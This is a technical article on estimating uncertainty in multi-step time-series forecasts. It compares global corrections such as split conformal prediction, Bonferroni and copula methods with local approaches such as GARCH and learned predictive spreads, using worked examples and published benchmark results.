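# Uncertainty estimates for multi-step time-series forecasts: local and global methods, and their effect on point accuracy

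## Multi-step forecasts and the ways their uncertainty varies

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as daily bicycle hires in a city, the flow of a river or the hourly demand for electricity. A multi-step forecaster takes the values seen so far and predicts the next several. Grid operators, hospitals and shops use such forecasts to decide how much to hold in reserve. The right reserve depends on how wrong the forecast could be, so a single best guess is rarely enough, and forecasters also estimate uncertainty. Some adjust every forecast by one rule, fitted to the average size of past errors. Others estimate a spread that changes with the date, the distance into the future and the series' recent values. Forecasters also disagree on whether stated probabilities need to be right only on average, and on whether learning to estimate uncertainty makes a model's best guess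 slightly worse.

### Origins, steps and intervals

The forecast origin is the date $t$ at which someone makes a forecast, using only data available by then. The horizon step $h$ is the number of steps from the origin to a predicted value, and $H$ is the last step. For example, Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, ran three forecasting models on the latest 256 daily values of a series, recorded the predictions for the next 16 days, then moved the origin forward by one day and repeated this through the test period. Most dates therefore received 16 forecasts, each from a different origin. Every error has both an origin and a step, and much of what follows depends on distinguishing the two.

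A point forecast $\hat y_{t+h}$ is the single number given for a future value. A predictive distribution $F$ assigns probabilities to the possible values. Its quantile at level $\tau$ is the number that the outcome should fall below with probability $\tau$, so the range from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile is an 80% prediction interval. This is the widest symmetric interval directly available from the three models in Cho and Matteson's experiment, which output nine quantiles from 10% to 90%.

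There are two basic ways to forecast multiple steps. A direct forecaster outputs all $H$ values at once. A recursive forecaster predicts one step (or one short block), adds the prediction to the input as if it were observed data, and repeats. Both can give identical point forecasts, but they treat uncertainty quite differently.

### Variance that grows with the horizon

Take a series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus fresh noise:

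$$y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_t) = 1.$$

Suppose today's value is 5 and the forecaster knows the rule exactly. The best point forecasts are 4, 3.2 and 2.56. The error at step 1 is just the new noise $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, with variance 1. At step 2 the error is $\varepsilon_{t+2} + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$, because four fifths of the first day's surprise carries over, and its variance is $1 + 0.64 = 1.64$. At step 3 it is $1 + 0.64 + 0.41 = 2.05$. In general

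$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error at step } h) = \sum_{i=0}^{h-1} 0.64^{\,i} = \frac{1 - 0.64^{h}}{1 - 0.64},$$

which tends to $1/0.36 \approx 2.78$. That limit is the variance of the series itself. Far enough ahead, today's value carries almost no information, and the forecast can do no better than the long-run mean.

If the noise is normal, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, so its half-width is 1.28 at step 1, 1.64 at step 2 and 1.83 at step 3, and it approaches 2.13 as the horizon grows. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* notes that intervals usually widen with the horizon, though those from some non-linear forecasting methods do not.

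Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, express the same growth as a share. Write $X$ for the recent past and $Y_h$ for the value $h$ steps ahead. The law of total variance splits the variability of $Y_h$ in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_h) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_h \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y_h \mid X)\big].$$

The left-hand term of the sum is the part explained by the past. The right-hand term is the spread among futures with the same past, which no forecaster can remove. Green and colleagues divide the right-hand term by the total and call the result the conditional uncertainty gap. In the example, the gap equals $1 - 0.64^h$, which is 36% at step 1, 59% at step 2, 74% at step 3 and nearly 99% at step 10.

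At step 2, a recursive forecaster that feeds back only its point forecasts treats the predicted 4 as an observed 4, so it reports a variance of 1 when the true figure is 1.64. Its nominal 80% interval then contains about 68% of outcomes at step 2, and about 56% far into the future. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied time-series foundation models, which are forecasters pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. Two of them, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM, feed back only the mean or median. Moirai 2.0 instead continues the forecast separately from each predicted quantile, and another approach draws many random trajectories, feeding back a sampled value each time. Even with these remedies, every recursive model in the study was overconfident over long horizons, more so when each pass predicted only a short block. Models that could output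 the whole horizon without recursion tended to be better calibrated. The random trajectories did better than the quantile branches but needed far more computation.

### Variance that changes with the date

In the example so far, the uncertainty depends only on $h$. The half-width at step 2 is 1.64 whether the month is calm or in crisis. In real data, the typical size of errors at a given step is rarely so constant. In the bicycle data that Cho and Matteson examined, large errors clustered in the summer months, when demand peaked.

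Economists met this problem decades ago. Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, objected to the standard assumption of a constant one-period forecast variance and let the variance depend on recent errors. The name shortens to ARCH, and "heteroscedasticity" simply means unequal variance. In the simplest version,

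$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \varepsilon_t^2,$$

so a large error today, in either direction, means a wide distribution tomorrow. Engle applied a model of this family to British inflation and found that the estimated variances rose substantially in the 1970s. One property of these processes matters a good deal here: the variance given the recent past moves about, while the long-run variance stays constant. Someone who looks only at the average size of errors will see nothing amiss.

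The simplest ARCH model has a memory of one period. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, lengthened it by adding the previous variance to the equation. The result is GARCH(1,1):

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = \omega + a\,\varepsilon_t^2 + b\,\sigma_t^2 .$$

Here $\omega$ sets a floor on the variance, $a$ sets how strongly the latest error counts, and $b$ sets how slowly the effect fades. If $a + b < 1$, the variance has a long-run level of $\omega/(1-a-b)$. The model is crude but has lasted. Bollerslev (2023) notes in *The story of GARCH* that it has been hard to beat convincingly on new data, even with more elaborate versions.

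Let $\omega = 0.1$, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, which gives a long-run variance of 1. Suppose the variance stands at that level when an error of 3 arrives, three times the usual standard deviation. For the next day,

$$\sigma^2_{t+1} = 0.1 + 0.2 \times 9 + 0.7 \times 1 = 2.6 .$$

For the day after, the forecaster doesn't yet know the next error, so its expected square, 2.6, stands in for it:

$$\sigma^2_{t+2} = 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.7) \times 2.6 = 2.44 .$$

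From the same origin, each further step moves the forecast variance a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so it falls to about 1.33 by step 16. If the next day is quiet, with an error of 0.5, forecasting again from that day gives $0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.25 + 0.7 \times 2.6 = 1.97$ for the following day, down from 2.44.

The two kinds of variation combine. With this changing noise in the first example, the error variance at step 2 becomes $\sigma^2_{t+2} + 0.64\,\sigma^2_{t+1}$, and step 3 adds one more term. The table gives the results for three origins. At the quiet origin, $\sigma_t^2$ has fallen to 0.6 after a long calm period, and the latest error is zero.

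| Forecast origin | Error variance, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a quiet stretch | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| At the long-run level | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.05 |
| Just after the shock | 2.60 | 4.10 | 4.92 |

Uncertainty varies with the horizon along each row and with the forecast date down each column. In this example the date matters more, because a one-step forecast made just after the shock is less certain than a three-step forecast made on an ordinary day. A one-step interval with a fixed half-width of 1.28 would contain 80% of outcomes on the ordinary day, about 92% in the quiet stretch and about 57% after the shock.

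### Scores for points, distributions and intervals

To compare forecasters one needs measures of error. For $n$ point forecasts $\hat y_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, the usual two are mean squared error and mean absolute error:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i - \hat y_i| .$$

With errors of 1, 1 and 4, the MAE is 2 and the MSE is 6. The largest error accounts for two thirds of the total absolute error and eight ninths of the total squared error. Forecasting the median minimises the expected MAE, while forecasting the mean minimises the expected MSE. An average over all horizon steps depends more on the later steps, where errors are bigger. In the constant-noise example, step 3 alone accounts for 44% of the expected squared error over three steps.

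The pinball loss scores a single quantile. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$,

$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q. \end{cases}$$

If $\tau = 0.9$ and $q = 10$, the loss is 1.8 for an outcome of 12 and 0.2 for an outcome of 8. Raising $q$ slightly reduces the loss by $\tau$ per unit if the outcome lies above $q$ and increases it by $1-\tau$ per unit if the outcome lies below. The expected loss is smallest when these effects balance on average, which happens when the outcome lies below $q$ with probability $\tau$. By definition, that value of $q$ is the $\tau$-quantile.

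Averaging the pinball loss over all levels and doubling it gives the continuous ranked probability score, CRPS, which one can also write as a squared distance between the predicted cumulative distribution $F$ and a step at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y, F^{-1}(\tau)\big)\,d\tau .$$

When $F$ puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error. Suppose outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The point forecast 0 has an expected CRPS of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the correct distribution. The distribution does slightly worse than the point forecast when the outcome is 0 (0.23 against 0) and better when the outcome is 2 (1.45 against 2).

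For intervals with lower and upper limits $L_i$ and $U_i$, Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, give the standard pair of measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{L_i \le y_i \le U_i\}, \qquad \text{mean width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(U_i - L_i).$$

Both are needed because they measure different qualities of a forecast. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecasts, and one can compute it without the outcomes. A forecaster who ignored the latest value and always issued the long-run distribution of the example series, with its variance of 2.78, would be perfectly calibrated on average, but the intervals at step 1 would be two thirds wider than necessary.

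CRPS and pinball loss combine calibration and sharpness in one number, so a good score does not establish good calibration. Adler and colleagues report that, on a set of blood-glucose series, ARIMA, a classical statistical model, appeared best calibrated by scaled pinball loss but not by a direct comparison of predicted quantiles with observed frequencies. The pinball score largely reflected point accuracy.

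### From global to local corrections

If a forecaster's intervals are the wrong width, someone might try to correct them using its past errors. The possible corrections form a range, and the example shows what each can and can't fix.

The most global method applies the same correction to every forecast. A common way to do this is split conformal prediction, which sets the half-width from the ranked sizes of errors on data kept out of training. In the constant-noise example, the pooled errors from steps 1 to 3 have an average variance of 1.56, and setting the half-width from that variance gives 1.60 at every step. Coverage is then 89% at step 1, 79% at step 2 and 74% at step 3, although the average, 81%, is close to the 80% target.

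Fitting a separate correction to each horizon step removes that fault and only requires sorting the errors by $h$ first. These corrections are still global in that they apply equally at every date, so they fix the differences along the rows of the table above but not those down the columns.

Adaptive conformal inference, the method Sanchela and Anand set out to improve, adjusts its intervals over time, widening the next one after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a hit. It needs no model of why errors grow, but it responds only to whether an outcome fell outside the interval, so a narrow miss and a large one produce the same adjustment.

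The most local methods make the width depend on the recent past. A GARCH model estimates it from the sizes of recent errors, and Cho and Matteson fit a separate one for each horizon step. In a heteroscedastic model, the forecaster itself predicts a changing spread along with the central value. Such methods can in principle let the width vary with both time and horizon, but they have more to estimate and so more room for error. GARCH variance forecasts also return to a long-run level, so the effect of a recent shock fades as $h$ grows.

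Calibration requirements for an interval also range from global to individual. Sanchela and Anand call an interval globally calibrated if it reaches its stated coverage on average over all histories, locally calibrated if it does so within a window of neighbouring times (perhaps 24 hours for a power grid), and individually calibrated if it does so for every possible history. Nobody can directly verify individual calibration in a time series, because each history occurs once and has one outcome, so its observed coverage is either 0 or 1.

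Forecasters also use "global" to describe a model with one set of parameters for many series, as opposed to a separate model fitted to each. Adler and colleagues use the word this way when they describe the appeal of foundation models. This sense concerns the training data, not whether the uncertainty is global or local. A foundation model can output a different interval width at every origin, and a model fitted to one river can have the same error band all year. From here on, "global" refers only to the correction, and a model that is global in the training sense is called "a model trained on many series".

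### Noise in the data and doubt about the model

All the variances above are for a forecaster who knows the rule behind the series. In practice, the forecaster estimates the 0.8 from limited data. Suppose the true coefficient is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.9. With today's value at 5, the one-step forecast is then 3.5 or 4.5, and this uncertainty adds 0.25 to the error variance of 1. At step 2, the forecast is 2.45 or 4.05, and the uncertainty adds 0.64 to a noise variance of about 1.65. If today's value were 0, uncertainty about the coefficient would add nothing at either step, since both coefficients give a forecast of 0.

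More data reduces uncertainty about the coefficient, often called epistemic uncertainty, but does not reduce the noise, often called aleatoric uncertainty. A fitted GARCH variance or a learned spread mostly describes the noise and treats the model's parameters as known. Corrections fitted to held-out errors capture both kinds of uncertainty without separating them, because forecast errors reflect both.

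The distinction between them is also less clear than the arithmetic makes it seem. Engle pointed out that an apparent ARCH effect may come from a variable missing from the model, or from a structural change that the model ignores. The bicycle errors could be an example, because some of the summer spread might disappear if the forecaster knew the weather. A forecaster who has to issue an interval tomorrow without that variable may still get a better approximation from a changing variance than from a constant one. Engle thought so too, though he considered finding the missing variable better still.

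## The case for global calibration

Many forecasters already have a point forecasting model they trust but don't know the typical size of its errors. Global calibration estimates this from data kept out of training and leaves the model alone. Because the correction doesn't change the point forecast, it can't make it less accurate. It works with any model, including a commercial system that nobody can inspect. It also needs little data, since it estimates only one number, or one per horizon step. If errors are normal, a standard deviation estimated from 99 of them is typically off by about 7%, while one estimated from the latest ten is off by about 22%, so tracking local changes in spread makes the estimates noisier. The correction can also carry a coverage guarantee that holds even if the model is poor.

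Barber and Pananjady (2025) present much of this case in *Predictive inference for time series*. Classical intervals have strong guarantees, but only if the assumed statistical model is right, and they can mislead when applied to a black-box forecaster. Neural networks that output their own uncertainty avoid those assumptions but rarely come with guarantees. Conformal methods need weaker assumptions than classical intervals and have stronger guarantees than these networks usually do.

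### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a forecaster wants 80% intervals for the next value of a series and has 99 residuals, meaning errors on data that the model did not see in training. Split conformal prediction then works as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of each residual.
2. Sort the 99 values from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 80th smallest as the half-width.
4. Add it to and subtract it from every new point forecast.

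If the 80th smallest value is 1.3 and the model predicts 4, the interval runs from 2.7 to 5.3. In general, with $n$ residuals and an allowed miss rate $\alpha$, the half-width is the residual with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

which here is $100 \times 0.8 = 80$.

This works if all orderings of the 100 errors (the 99 old ones and the next one) are equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the next error is among the 80 smallest (ignoring ties), which has a probability of 80 in 100. The argument doesn't require normal errors or an accurate model, although a bad model will have wide intervals.

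The 80% coverage is an average over possible sets of residuals as well as over outcomes. An unlucky set of 99 residuals gives a half-width that is too small, so every later interval is too narrow. If the errors are independent, the true coverage varies around 80% with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points for 99 residuals and 1.3 points for 999.

### When errors depend on each other

The assumption that all orderings are equally likely is called exchangeability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it, but time series generally don't, because large errors cluster, and levels and habits change over the years. Multi-step forecasts add another problem, because errors from neighbouring origins share noise terms. In the constant-noise example from the first section, the step-2 error from one origin is $\varepsilon_{t+2} + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$ and the error from the next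 is $\varepsilon_{t+3} + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+2}$. Both contain $\varepsilon_{t+2}$, so their correlation is 0.49, even though the forecaster knows the exact rule behind the series.

In practice the method often works anyway, and Barber and Pananjady set out to explain why. They simulated errors that were each the sum of the latest $t+1$ independent shocks, so that errors up to $t$ dates apart were related. Coverage fell below its 90% target, but only by an amount roughly proportional to $t/n$. They then proved a bound of the same kind. For a forecaster trained on separate data, whose $n$ held-out errors come from a stationary process (one whose behaviour does not change over time), it gives

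$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha - \min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + 2\beta(\tau)\right\}.$$

Here $\beta(\tau)$ measures how strongly the errors before a gap of $\tau$ dates are related to those after it, and it is zero if they are independent. Suppose errors more than 15 dates apart are independent, as is roughly true at step 16 of a daily forecast. Then coverage falls by at most 15 percentage points with 99 residuals and 1.5 points with 999. Barber and Pananjady also show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, since some series lose coverage on this scale. If the model was trained on an earlier part of the same series, the bound is somewhat looser, because the first held-out errors are related to the training data.

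So dependence that fades has little effect on coverage if there are enough residuals. But if the standard deviation of normal errors permanently doubles after calibration, an 80% interval contains only 48% of outcomes, however many old residuals were used to calibrate it. The bound also applies only to coverage averaged over histories. The GARCH series in the first section is stationary and its dependence fades, yet a fixed interval covered only 57% of outcomes just after the shock.

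*Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) avoids the problem when data contain many separate series, such as the records of thousands of patients. It treats each whole series as one observation. The exact coverage guarantee then holds as long as the patients are exchangeable, even if the days within one patient's record depend on each other. The method doesn't help when there is only one series, such as the record of a single river or national economy.

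### Correcting a model's own quantiles

Split conformal prediction in its basic form gives every forecast at a given step the same width. If the model already outputs quantiles, a global correction can keep whatever variation they contain. Conformalized quantile regression, which Romano, Patterson and Candès introduced, does this by changing what it ranks. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert (2026), in *SAGA*, adapt it to multi-step forecasts. For predicted lower and upper quantiles $\hat q_{lo}$ and $\hat q_{hi}$, the score of an outcome $y$ is

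$$s = \max\left(\hat q_{lo} - y,\; y - \hat q_{hi}\right).$$

The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the model's interval and negative if it lies inside. With a predicted interval from 90 to 120, an outcome of 125 scores 5 and an outcome of 100 scores −10. The forecaster sorts the held-out scores, takes the one with rank $k$ as before, and moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount (or inwards, if it is negative). If the 80th of 99 scores is 3, the interval from 90 to 120 becomes 87 to 123, and a narrower one from 98 to 106 becomes 95 to 109. Every interval gets the same correction, so the widths still differ from date to date. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Cömert used the method on forecasts of Swedes' annual earnings, pooling the scores from all forecast years. Their 90% intervals contained 90.3% of outcomes overall and 87.6% in the worst-covered demographic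 group.

Another option, which Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon proposed in 2018, is to relabel the quantiles. For each held-out forecast, one records the quantile level at which the outcome fell. Suppose that 19% of outcomes fell below the model's 10% quantiles and 10% fell below its 3% quantiles. The model is overconfident, and the remedy is to report its 3% quantile as the 10% quantile. Repeating this comparison at all levels gives a curve from stated to observed probabilities. Isotonic regression fits the curve, requiring only that it never decrease, which keeps the quantiles in order.

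Relabelling changes intervals in proportion to the model's spread, whereas conformalized quantile regression adds a fixed amount. If the predictive distributions are normal, replacing the 10% quantile with the 3% quantile puts the lower bound 1.47 times as far from the median at every date. Which correction is better depends on whether the model's errors in width are proportional to its spread or constant. Relabelling can't produce a quantile outside the range that the model offers, so if an overconfident model's lowest output is the 10% quantile, there is no lower quantile to replace it with. Relabelling also moves the median if the share of outcomes below the stated median differs from half. A forecaster who uses the median as the point forecast then has to choose between the old number and the new one. Only corrections that act on the ends of the interval automatically leave point forecasts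 unchanged.

### Covering a whole path

With $H$ steps to forecast, one can pool the residuals from all steps to get a single half-width, or rank each step's residuals separately to get one half-width per step. As the first section showed, pooling gives too much coverage at early steps and too little at late ones. Separate ranking fixes this but leaves only $1/H$ as many residuals for each half-width.

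Even then, 80% coverage at each of 16 steps can leave far fewer than 80% of 16-step paths entirely within their intervals. If misses were independent across steps, only $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, of paths would stay inside at every step. If the same paths missed at every step, 80% would stay inside. Real forecasts fall between these extremes. In the constant-noise example, the errors at steps 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.62, and both values fall within their 80% intervals about 68% of the time, compared with 64% under independence. Coverage at each step is enough for a shop that restocks daily, but a hospital that must not run out of beds on any day of the next two weeks needs joint coverage, meaning coverage of the whole path.

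The Bonferroni rule guarantees joint coverage by dividing the allowed miss probability among the steps, because the probability of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate miss probabilities. For 80% joint coverage of 16 steps, each step may miss $20\%/16 = 1.25\%$ of the time, which requires 98.75% intervals. With normal errors, their half-width is 2.50 standard deviations, nearly twice the 1.28 of an 80% interval. With 99 residuals per step, the rule for $k$ gives $k = 99$, so the largest error alone determines the width at each step.

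Stankevičiūtė and colleagues tested the Bonferroni rule with recurrent neural networks on white blood cell counts (2 steps), brain signals (10 steps) and COVID-19 cases in British districts (50 steps). With ordinary 90% intervals at each step, joint coverage was 89.0%, 59.4% and 55.5%. Independent misses would have given 81%, 35% and under 1%, so the errors at different steps were related. With the Bonferroni rule, joint coverage rose to 94.0%, 96.5% and 89.7%. The COVID-19 result may fall just short of 90% because there were too few held-out series. Fifty steps require 99.8% intervals, and with 100 held-out series the required width would be the 101st smallest of 100 residuals, so no finite width can guarantee the coverage.

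They also report that a network trained to predict quantiles directly achieved joint coverage of only 89.3%, 48.0% and 15.0%. This comparison favors the conformal method, because a network that learns each step's quantiles has no coverage guarantee for whole paths. The conformal intervals without the Bonferroni rule are a fairer match. They did about as well as the network on the blood counts and better on the other two datasets, by 11 and 40 points.

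The Bonferroni rule has to allow for the worst case, in which misses at different steps never coincide. If they usually do coincide, much of the width is wasted. Copula methods estimate the overlap from data. A copula is a function that describes how several quantities move together, separately from how each one is distributed. For error sizes $s_1, \dots, s_H$ with distribution functions $F_1, \dots, F_H$, it is

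$$C(u_1, \dots, u_H) = P\big(F_1(s_1) \le u_1, \dots, F_H(s_H) \le u_H\big).$$

A copula gives the joint coverage of intervals with level $u_1$ at step 1, $u_2$ at step 2 and so on. In *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Sun and Yu (2022) divide the held-out series into two groups. They use one group to estimate the distribution of error sizes at each step. They then convert each error in the other group to its level in the distribution for that step, and search for the lowest set of levels at which the intervals would have contained the required share of whole paths.

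If all steps use the same level, the search is simple because only each path's highest level matters. For example, a path whose errors are at the 55%, 91% and 88% levels stays inside its intervals only if the common level is at least 91%. Suppose that, over 16 steps, 80% of the held-out paths have a highest level below 95%. Then 95% intervals are enough for 80% joint coverage, whereas the Bonferroni correction would use 98.75% intervals. With normal errors, the 95% intervals are about a fifth narrower.

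Sun and Yu compared the two approaches with a coverage target of 90%. On COVID-19 cases, Bonferroni regions contained 95.4% of paths, while copula regions contained 90.5% and were a third narrower. On car trajectories 30 steps long, Bonferroni regions covered 98.8% of paths, while copula regions covered 90.2% and had 68% less area. The reduction was only 9% on one set of simulated particles, where the Bonferroni regions were not much larger than needed. But estimating the overlap uses up data. With 100 held-out COVID-19 series to divide between the two tasks, coverage fell below the target in one of three trials.

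*TRACE-CRC* (Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) directly compares these choices. It forecasts simulated radio channels 20 steps ahead, using 300 paths for calibration and 700 for testing. Each value is a matrix, so a radius around the predicted matrix replaces the half-width. The target was for 90% of paths to stay within the radius at all 20 steps.

| Global correction | Whole paths covered | Mean radius |
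|---|---|---|
| One radius from pooled errors | 64.2% | 12.98 |
| One radius per step | 71.0% | 10.73 |
| One radius from each path's largest error | 88.2% | 19.52 |
| A radius per step plus one common margin | 90.3% | 14.30 |
| Bonferroni | 96.8% | 20.00 |
| Copula | 89.2% | 14.87 |

Separate radii beat the pooled radius on both measures. Adding a common margin, set from each path's worst excess over the per-step radii, did about as well as the copula and is much simpler. Rezaei and colleagues did slightly better, with 93.3% coverage and a mean radius of 13.64, by also sorting paths into easy and hard ones before calibrating, which makes their correction no longer purely global.

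Neither kind of interval can be added up to give a range for a total. If twelve monthly errors are independent and of equal size, the standard deviation of the annual error is 3.5 times the monthly one. If the errors are identical, it is 12 times, even though the monthly intervals are the same. Sabashvili (2026), in *Simulation-Augmented Multi-Step Split Conformal Prediction for Aggregated Forecasts*, simulates 10,000 paths by adding blocks of consecutive past errors to the forecast, then takes the range from their totals. On monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, the resulting 90% intervals covered the actual annual total 83.1% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the statistical model's own simulations. On sales series from 2,000 companies, coverage was 89.3%, compared with 75.3%. Copulas are an alternative, but they need many series, while this method works with one.

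### Average calibration in practice

If models are often well calibrated on average before any correction, a global correction would change little, and its defenders can say that average calibration is a solved problem. The best evidence that models are often this well calibrated comes from *Beyond Accuracy*, in which Adler and colleagues tested five time-series foundation models without further training or correction, along with ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network fitted to each dataset. They used six datasets and more than 450,000 forecasts, each 64 steps long. For each of nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, they computed the share of outcomes at or below it and took the absolute difference from the stated level. If 12% of outcomes fall at or below the 10% quantile, the gap is 2 percentage points. The table shows the average gap over the nine quantiles.

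| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Reported crimes, daily | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Patents, monthly | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

Apart from patents, the foundation models were mostly within 5 points, and they showed no general tendency towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Accurate point forecasts were not a precondition. On blood glucose, the median forecasts missed by about six times the typical change between consecutive readings, yet the quantiles were off by 5 points at most. (Two of the models had seen the shop sales data in training, which may have helped them there.)

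ARIMA's large gaps are in some ways the best evidence for a global correction. On the hourly reviews, its 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals contained too many outcomes, by about 35 percentage points on average. Adler and colleagues also ran the models on random noise, where ARIMA ought to be nearly perfect. Its point forecasts were the most accurate, but its intervals were twice as wide as necessary, which one scaling factor would fix. This result also suggests that part of ARIMA's poor showing comes from how the study computed its intervals, not from the model itself.

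The patents data are the most important exception. Every model's intervals were too narrow on these data, and the test period started in 2004, after more than two decades of earlier data. A correction fitted to the earlier years would help only as far as the errors in those years resembled the errors in the test period.

These results are stronger support for the claim that average calibration is attainable than for the claim that a point forecaster plus one correction is enough. The foundation models were trained to predict quantiles, not single points, by minimising pinball loss, and their intervals can change from date to date. Adler and colleagues consider this training the likely reason for the models' good calibration. When the researchers replaced the quantile outputs with a normal distribution, the same models became consistently underconfident, while more flexible distributions did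 as well as the quantiles.

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) tests the global view more closely by comparing different corrections applied to the same ARIMA forecasts. The benchmark uses more than 3,000 monthly sales series from several countries and industries, with 12-step forecasts and a 90% coverage target. It measures coverage and the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it. At the 90% level, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval.

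Split conformal prediction with a separate half-width per step met the coverage target and had the best Winkler score. ARIMA's own intervals came second, and adaptive conformal inference, which reacts to recent misses, came third. The three were so close that the difference became statistically significant only after Sabashvili added more series. Two other, more elaborate methods, one using an ensemble of models and the other predicting the next errors from recent ones, fell short of 90% coverage. ARIMA's second place strengthens the suspicion about its intervals in *Beyond Accuracy*, since both studies used the same library.

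The winning method is not fully global, because it keeps adding new residuals as the months pass, but it gives old and new errors equal weight. Monthly sales may also favour this method, since a business with only a few years of monthly records has little data for learning how the spread changes. The elaborate methods ran with default settings, and tuning might have helped them.

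## The case for learning local uncertainty inside the forecaster

A neural network that predicts tomorrow's demand reads the last few hundred values of the series, which show whether demand has recently been calm or erratic. If the network outputs only one number per step, a global correction added after training doesn't receive this information. The network can instead output the uncertainty of each coming step along with the forecast.

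Each date has only one outcome, which is almost no evidence of spread. The network can instead learn spread from the outcomes that followed similar windows among the many thousands in its training data. A GARCH model also combines information from different dates, but it compares them only by the sizes of past errors, while a network can use anything in the window, such as the time of day or the level of the series. However, the network gives no coverage guarantee, and the reliability of its spread estimates depends on how closely the training windows match the new one.

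*Beyond Accuracy* covers five time-series foundation models. A later study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), groups a wider set of models by what they output.

| Output for each future step | Training loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a density | Negative log-likelihood | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1.x, Moirai-MoE, Toto 1.0 |
| Probabilities over bins | Cross-entropy | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
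| Quantiles | Pinball loss | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, TimesFM |
| Sampled paths | Flow matching or diffusion | Sundial, TimeDiT |

### From squared error to a likelihood

Suppose the network treats the value at step $h$ as normal, with mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$. The density at the outcome $y$ is

$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_h}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu_h)^2}{2\sigma_h^2}\right).$$

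Training should make this density high for the outcomes that occurred. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which training should make low:

$$-\log p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi + \log\sigma_h + \frac{(y-\mu_h)^2}{2\sigma_h^2}.$$

The last term penalises errors relative to the predicted spread. The term $\log\sigma_h$ penalises a wide spread, so the network can't minimise the loss by always predicting a huge spread. If an outcome is 2 units from the predicted mean, the loss, leaving out the constant, is 2.00 for $\sigma_h = 1$, 1.19 for $\sigma_h = 2$ and 1.51 for $\sigma_h = 4$. For a group of forecasts with similar pasts, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma_h^2$ equals their mean squared error.

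If $\sigma_h$ is the same constant $\sigma$ everywhere, the first two terms are constant too. Training can then reduce only the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, so minimising the NLL is the same as minimising the MSE. A forecaster trained on MSE therefore behaves as if errors were normal with a constant spread. Estimating that spread afterwards from held-out errors is a simple global correction.

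Letting the spread vary can lower the NLL even if the means stay the same. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of all dates and 2 on the other half. The best constant spread is 1.46, and the average loss, again without the constant, is 0.88. With the right spread on each date, the loss falls to 0.50. The MSE is 2.125 in both cases, so distinguishing the two kinds of date doesn't lower the loss of a network trained on MSE.

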